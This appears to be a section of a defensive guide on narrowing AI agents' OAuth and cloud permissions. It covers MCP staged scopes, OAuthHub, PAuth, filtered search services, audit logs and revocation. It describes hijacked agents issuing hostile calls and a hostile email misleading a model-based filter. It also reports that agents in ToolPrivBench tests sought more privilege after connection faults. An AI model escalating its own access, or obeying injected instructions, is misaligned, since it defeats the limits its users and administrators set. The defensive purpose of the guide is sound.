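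Several makers of authorization servers, including Auth0, Authlete and Connect2id, support the extension. But the service that holds the data also has to process the details, and neither Gmail nor Microsoft Graph seems to accept them for mail or files. A company can use the extension for its own internal systems, where it controls both the authorization server and the service that holds the data. The large providers have less reason to adopt it quickly, because they would have to change their interfaces without breaking existing applications.

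Sharma and colleagues object that the application must know every value when it requests access. If later values in a task depend on the results of earlier steps, the user would end up approving each call. This matters less for the invoice job, where one request with a sender and a date is enough.

### Asking for scopes in stages with MCP

An application can also begin with a narrow permission and ask for more when it needs it. Many agents reach their tools through MCP, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the revision of 28 July, sets out how this should work:

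1. The agent's client sends a request without a token.
2. The server refuses it and names the scopes that the request needs, such as files:read.
3. The client asks the user for those scopes.
4. If a later request needs more, the server refuses again and names what that request needs.
5. The client asks for its earlier scopes and the new ones together, then repeats the request.

The user therefore decides whether to grant wider access when there is a concrete reason for it. The refusal in step 4 also includes the error insufficient_scope, so a well-made client can tell a missing permission from a lost connection. Agents in the ToolPrivBench tests often responded to connection faults by seeking more privilege.

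But the agent's access only grows under this procedure, because each new request includes the earlier scopes. An agent that needed to write one file keeps its write access until somebody removes it. If the server doesn't name any scopes in step 2, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, that list should be minimal, but a careless developer may put every scope on it. MCP servers that run on the user's computer don't follow the procedure and normally take their credentials from the computer's settings.

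Staged requests can also cause an infinite loop. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes one that occurred when its server named only the scopes for the current operation and the client didn't keep the earlier ones. Presumably each new token lacked a permission that the previous one had, so the next request failed and the client started again. Under the July revision, the client is responsible for keeping its earlier scopes and should give up after a few attempts.

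### OAuthHub filters data on the user's device

If a provider offers only broad scopes, another program can hold the broad permission and pass on narrower access. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) presents such a program, built for a user's own computer or phone.

They first examined 62 applications, mostly from Google's marketplace for workplace software, and compared the access that each requested with what its job seemed to need. They judged that 50 of the 62, or 81%, requested more than necessary. Here are four of them:

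| Application | What it requests | What its job needs |
|---|---|---|
| Uber Travel | All mail and the mail settings | Flight details |
| WellyBox | All mail and the mail settings | Attached receipts |
| Doodle | All calendars, with permission to edit events | Free and busy times, and permission to create events |
| Notability | All Drive files, with permission to delete them | The files that Notability created |

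The 81% figure is a judgement, because the researchers inferred each application's needs from its description. They also read the source code or watched the network traffic of 11 of the applications and found nothing that contradicted their view. For closed-source applications, they could see only the part that runs on the user's device.

Not all of the 50 need new technology. Google's drive.file scope already covers files that an application creates, so Notability could probably use it for backups. Uber has no such option because Gmail has no scope for flight confirmations.

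Li and colleagues also found that seven applications needed data once, during installation, 36 needed it when the user did something, and 19 needed it on a schedule. Almost none needed to fetch data at any moment without the user noticing, as an ordinary OAuth token allows. A program on the user's device can therefore mediate the applications' access to data even though the device isn't always on.

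With OAuthHub, Uber's request for flight details works like this:

1. Uber's developer writes a manifest, a short list of standard operations. It fetches mail, keeps messages about flights, extracts the dates and sends them to Uber.
2. The user sees a description of these steps and a preview of the data that would leave her device, and accepts or refuses.
3. OAuthHub fetches her mail from Google with an ordinary broad scope.
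4. It runs the manifest on her device and sends Uber the dates.

Uber never receives a Google token. The user can also limit how often an application gets data, set an end date, and look at a log of past requests. A developer who wants different data has to submit a new manifest for approval.

To evaluate OAuthHub, two of the researchers wrote manifests for 218 applications from four marketplaces and found only six that it couldn't support. Those six have to react to other people's actions, such as a colleague submitting code while the user's computer is off. Filtering out irrelevant items would help 161 of the 218, and dropping unneeded fields would help 139.

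Eighteen computer science students then wrote small programs with both OAuthHub and the providers' usual interfaces. They took 9.1 minutes on average with OAuthHub and 18.0 without it. The researchers ran the students' manifests on data from their own accounts, including 500 emails. The manifests held back 96% of the emails, so an application would have received about 20 instead of 500.

In a survey of 100 people, 42.5% said they would probably refuse Zoom's ordinary calendar request, but only 12.0% said so of the OAuthHub version. For Uber and Notability, refusals fell by 56% and 78%. One participant wanted to give Uber a separate folder for travel mail, much like the bookkeeper's second mailbox. Participants were only imagining these choices, and people in a hurry to use an application may behave differently.

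The delay was small, at 195 milliseconds on a computer and 849 on a phone. Adoption is the bigger obstacle, because users have to install OAuthHub and each application's developer has to add it as a way to sign in, which took 44 to 51 new lines of code in three sample applications. A developer who profits from having all of a user's mail has little reason to add it.

OAuthHub would suit an invoice agent well, because a manifest can specify the supplier and the date range. A general assistant's next question may need a filter that nobody has written, so OAuthHub would be a poor fit for it.

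### PAuth authorises the steps of a task

PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues propose, derives permission from the task itself. A user writes "if my Citi balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account", and each bank works out which requests should follow. The procedure is roughly this:

1. The user approves and signs the text of the task, and the agent's software sends it to both banks.
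2. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary code, without a model, then extracts a "slice", the exact call that this bank should expect. Chase expects a transfer to Citi of one quarter of whatever balance Citi reports.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an "envelope", a signed record of the value and how it arose.
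4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope.
5. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000, computes a quarter of it and makes the payment.

If a hijacked agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, the request doesn't match the slice, so Chase asks the user. The agent can't forge the balance because it can't produce Citi's signature. It never holds a general permission to make transfers, so no such permission remains after the task.

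The researchers tested PAuth on AuthBench, a set of 100 banking, workplace chat, travel, office and shopping tasks built on AgentDojo, an existing benchmark for prompt injection. They also wrote 634 hostile calls, each of which changed an amount or recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 and referred them to the user. After the researchers rewrote the vague tasks, it accepted all 100 without asking the user anything.

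PAuth stopped the hostile calls, but this was a fairly easy test because it compares each call with an exact expectation and the researchers built the hostile calls to differ from it. For an approver, it is more useful to know that only 71 of the 100 tasks went through as originally worded. The other 29 left something open, such as "add her to the necessary channels", so PAuth had to ask the user. The researchers don't give separate results for read-only calls.

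PAuth also rests on some demanding assumptions:

- The user reads every task carefully before signing it, and her screen shows the text that the servers will get.
- Each server's model translates the task correctly. Four models did so on every task they tried, though three of them tried only some of the tasks.
- A server tells the truth about its own data.
- The user accepts that every server involved can read the whole task.

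The third assumption is reasonable, since a bank that reports false balances is a problem with or without agents. The first is the hardest to believe, given how people treat consent screens. A wrong translation will usually cause an unnecessary question, because PAuth refuses anything unexpected.

The translation cost $0.002 to $0.038 per task on average, depending on the model, and each server has to pay for its own translation. Mail services, banks and shops would also all have to install PAuth, which is the larger expense. Until they do, a company could run a trusted proxy that holds the ordinary OAuth tokens and makes the checks for them.

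### When the agent has to search first

Both systems work best when somebody can describe the data in advance, but an agent often can't know what to read until it has searched. If a manager asks for "the contract that mentions the Hamburg warehouse", nobody can name the file in a session policy before the search. An agent can rewrite a vague task for PAuth to include the missing details, but it first needs separate permission to read the message that contains them.

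This is a good objection to very narrow grants, but it doesn't follow that the agent needs to read everything. Something has to search the whole mailbox or Drive, and that can be a separate service that passes on only the matches. For the invoice task it would work like this:

1. The service holds gmail.readonly, and the agent holds no Google token.
2. The bookkeeper sets a rule, for example "messages from this supplier, this year, at most 20 per day".
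3. The agent sends a search.
4. The service runs the search, discards any result that breaks the rule, returns the rest and records what it returned.

If 15 messages match, an attacker who hijacks the agent can read 15 messages instead of 40,000. This limit holds only if a rule restricts which queries the service answers. Otherwise, a hijacked agent can search for "password" or request all messages from each month in turn.

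A vaguer task needs a looser rule. The manager could let the agent search all contracts but receive only the best three matches, or only the paragraphs that mention the search term. A determined attacker could still extract a lot by running many searches, so a daily limit matters more here than for invoices.

Somebody has to run the service, and whoever does so can read everything:

| Who runs the search | Whom the user has to trust | Main cost |
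|---|---|---|
| The mail provider | Nobody new, since it already has the mail | The provider has to build it |
| A program on her own device | The program's makers and the device's security | It works only while the device is on |
| Her company | Its administrators | Staff have to run and update it |
| The agent's vendor | The vendor, with access to the whole mailbox | Little extra work for her |

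The provider is in principle the best place to narrow a read grant, because the broad permission never leaves it. Rich Authorization Requests would be one way to build this. Narrowing at the vendor, as with Merge's "selective sync", is the weakest option because anyone who steals the vendor's token gets the whole mailbox.

A company that puts 500 mailboxes behind one service also creates a new and attractive target, because an attacker who breaks into the service gets all 20 million messages at once. The service is therefore only worth having if it is much simpler than the agent and doesn't follow instructions in the messages it reads. A plain filter by sender and date meets both conditions. A service that uses a language model to pick out relevant messages is more flexible, but a hostile email might cause it to release the wrong ones.

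Filtering also causes failures. If the supplier starts sending invoices from a new address, the agent won't find them and may report that there are none. The bookkeeper should know how many to expect.

### Consent fatigue and developers' costs

Narrower permissions can mean more approval prompts. If the bookkeeper had to approve a search and then each of 15 messages, she would see 16 prompts for one small job. Sharma and colleagues argue that people can't check a stream of low-level calls and will turn on automatic approval, much as Invariant Labs saw with "Always Allow". In AuthBench, 44 of the 100 tasks need at least three calls and 26 need at least five.

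The better designs prompt users less often but more precisely. With PAuth, the user approves the whole task once. The Model Context Protocol specification tells servers to list all the scopes an operation needs in one refusal, so that the client doesn't request them one at a time. For servers that pass requests on to another company's service, the protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires consent pages to name the application and list the specific scopes.

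None of this helps a user who approves without reading. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could submit a manifest with no filter and that users might accept it. An organisation is safer if an administrator sets the limits once. Employees then see a prompt only when an agent asks for access beyond those limits, which should happen rarely enough for them to notice.

Narrow scopes also make more work for developers, who must handle refusals in the middle of a task, keep track of which scopes they hold and explain each new request to the user. A single broad scope avoids this work, which probably explains many excessive requests better than bad intentions do. One reason to do the extra work is that people in the OAuthHub survey were much less likely to refuse a narrow request.

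### Which reads leave a record

Logs can show an approver what an agent has read, but providers record changes more thoroughly than reads. The usual defaults are as follows.

| Service | Reads in the log by default | Reads that an administrator usually has to switch on |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Control-plane reads, and requests for values in Secrets Manager and Parameter Store | Downloads from S3 and reads from DynamoDB tables |
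| Microsoft 365 | Opened and downloaded files and, with most business licences, opened mail | A full record of requests to Microsoft Graph |
| Google Workspace | Viewed and downloaded Drive files, in most paid editions | Depends on the edition |
| Google Cloud | BigQuery reads | Most other reads, including files and secrets |

These defaults depend on the licence and change over time, so an administrator should test them. She can open a harmless file with the agent's account and check whether the log records it. If it doesn't, she won't be able to find out after an incident what the agent read.

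AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, keeps 90 days of control-plane events without any setup. If an agent with ReadOnlyAccess downloaded all 3,000 contracts from the earlier example, the default log would not show the downloads. AWS charges for recording them, which can be expensive for a busy bucket. A company can limit the cost by recording reads only for buckets that hold sensitive files.

A log entry also contains little of the data that a request returned. CloudTrail records that an agent listed the company's Lambda functions, but not the environment variables in the response. After an incident, the company should assume that the agent saw every password in those variables.

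Microsoft has capped the number of records it makes of opened mail. If a mailbox produces more than about 1,000 in a day, Microsoft may stop recording opened mail there for the next 24 hours. An agent that copies a whole mailbox is much more likely to reach this limit than a person reading her mail.

The owner of a personal Gmail account can see which applications have access to it and what kind of access each has, but can't see a list of the messages those applications opened.

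A connector can make logs harder to interpret. If an MCP server passes a user's token straight on to another service, that service's log may show a different source from the server that forwarded the request. Model Context Protocol guidance forbids this. Logs are also easier to interpret when each agent has its own identity and each task has its own name. In the AWS example above, the session name october-invoices would appear in CloudTrail next to everything the agent did in that session.

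### Finding permissions that nobody uses

A grant often outlives the task it was for, and providers have tools to find what an agent no longer uses:

- AWS's Access Analyzer can list roles, keys and individual permissions that have been idle for a chosen period. AWS charges for this.
- Google Cloud compares the permissions in a role with those that its holder used, normally over the last 90 days, and recommends a smaller role.
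- Microsoft's app governance, a part of its Defender for Cloud Apps product, points out applications with Graph permissions they haven't used.

These reports track which operations were used, but not which objects they were used on. If the invoice agent opens one message a week, a report will show gmail.readonly as a permission in active use. The other 39,988 messages won't appear in it, so the approver needs the read log to see that the agent didn't need them.

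The tools can also miss reads. When Access Analyzer generates a narrower policy from past activity, it can't identify individual reads of S3 files, so the policy may lack s3:GetObject even if the agent uses it every day. The administrator then has to add it by hand for the right prefix. An agent that prepares the annual accounts will look idle for eleven months, so the administrator should ask its owner before removing any of its permissions.

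### How long access lasts and how to withdraw it

Most providers let an application keep its access as long as the application keeps using it. Li and colleagues report that most providers end access only after six months without use, and that a few never end it. Google's limit is six months. Microsoft's refresh tokens usually last 90 days, but an application gets a new one each time it uses the old one. An agent that runs every night therefore never reaches either limit and keeps its access until somebody withdraws it.

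An approver should check whether the agent needs a refresh token. An agent that works only while the user is present can work with just a short-lived access token. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the client may ask for a refresh token, but the authorization server decides whether to issue one. MCP's *2207 oidc refresh token guidance* warns that a malicious client could falsely describe itself as a type that needs long-lived tokens, and suggests that authorization servers also check the client's domain or reputation.

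Deleting the agent or cancelling its subscription doesn't necessarily end its access, because the vendor may still have the refresh token. The user or an administrator has to withdraw it at the provider:

- **Google:** She removes the application on her account's page for third-party connections. Changing her password also cancels refresh tokens that include Gmail scopes, but she shouldn't rely on this for Drive.
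- **Microsoft 365:** An administrator disables the application in Entra and removes its permissions. An access token that it already holds may keep working for an hour or so.
- **GitHub:** She deletes the token or revokes the application in her settings. For a GitHub App, an organisation owner uninstalls it.
- **AWS:** An administrator can't cancel temporary credentials one by one, but can tell AWS to refuse every session that began before a certain time. She also has to stop the program that starts new sessions.

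After a break-in, the administrator should first withdraw the agent's access, wait until the last access token has expired, and then change every password and key the agent could reach. If she changes passwords while the attacker can still read the mailbox, the attacker may read the reset links. The vendor may also have copies of the messages it fetched, so she has to ask it to delete them.
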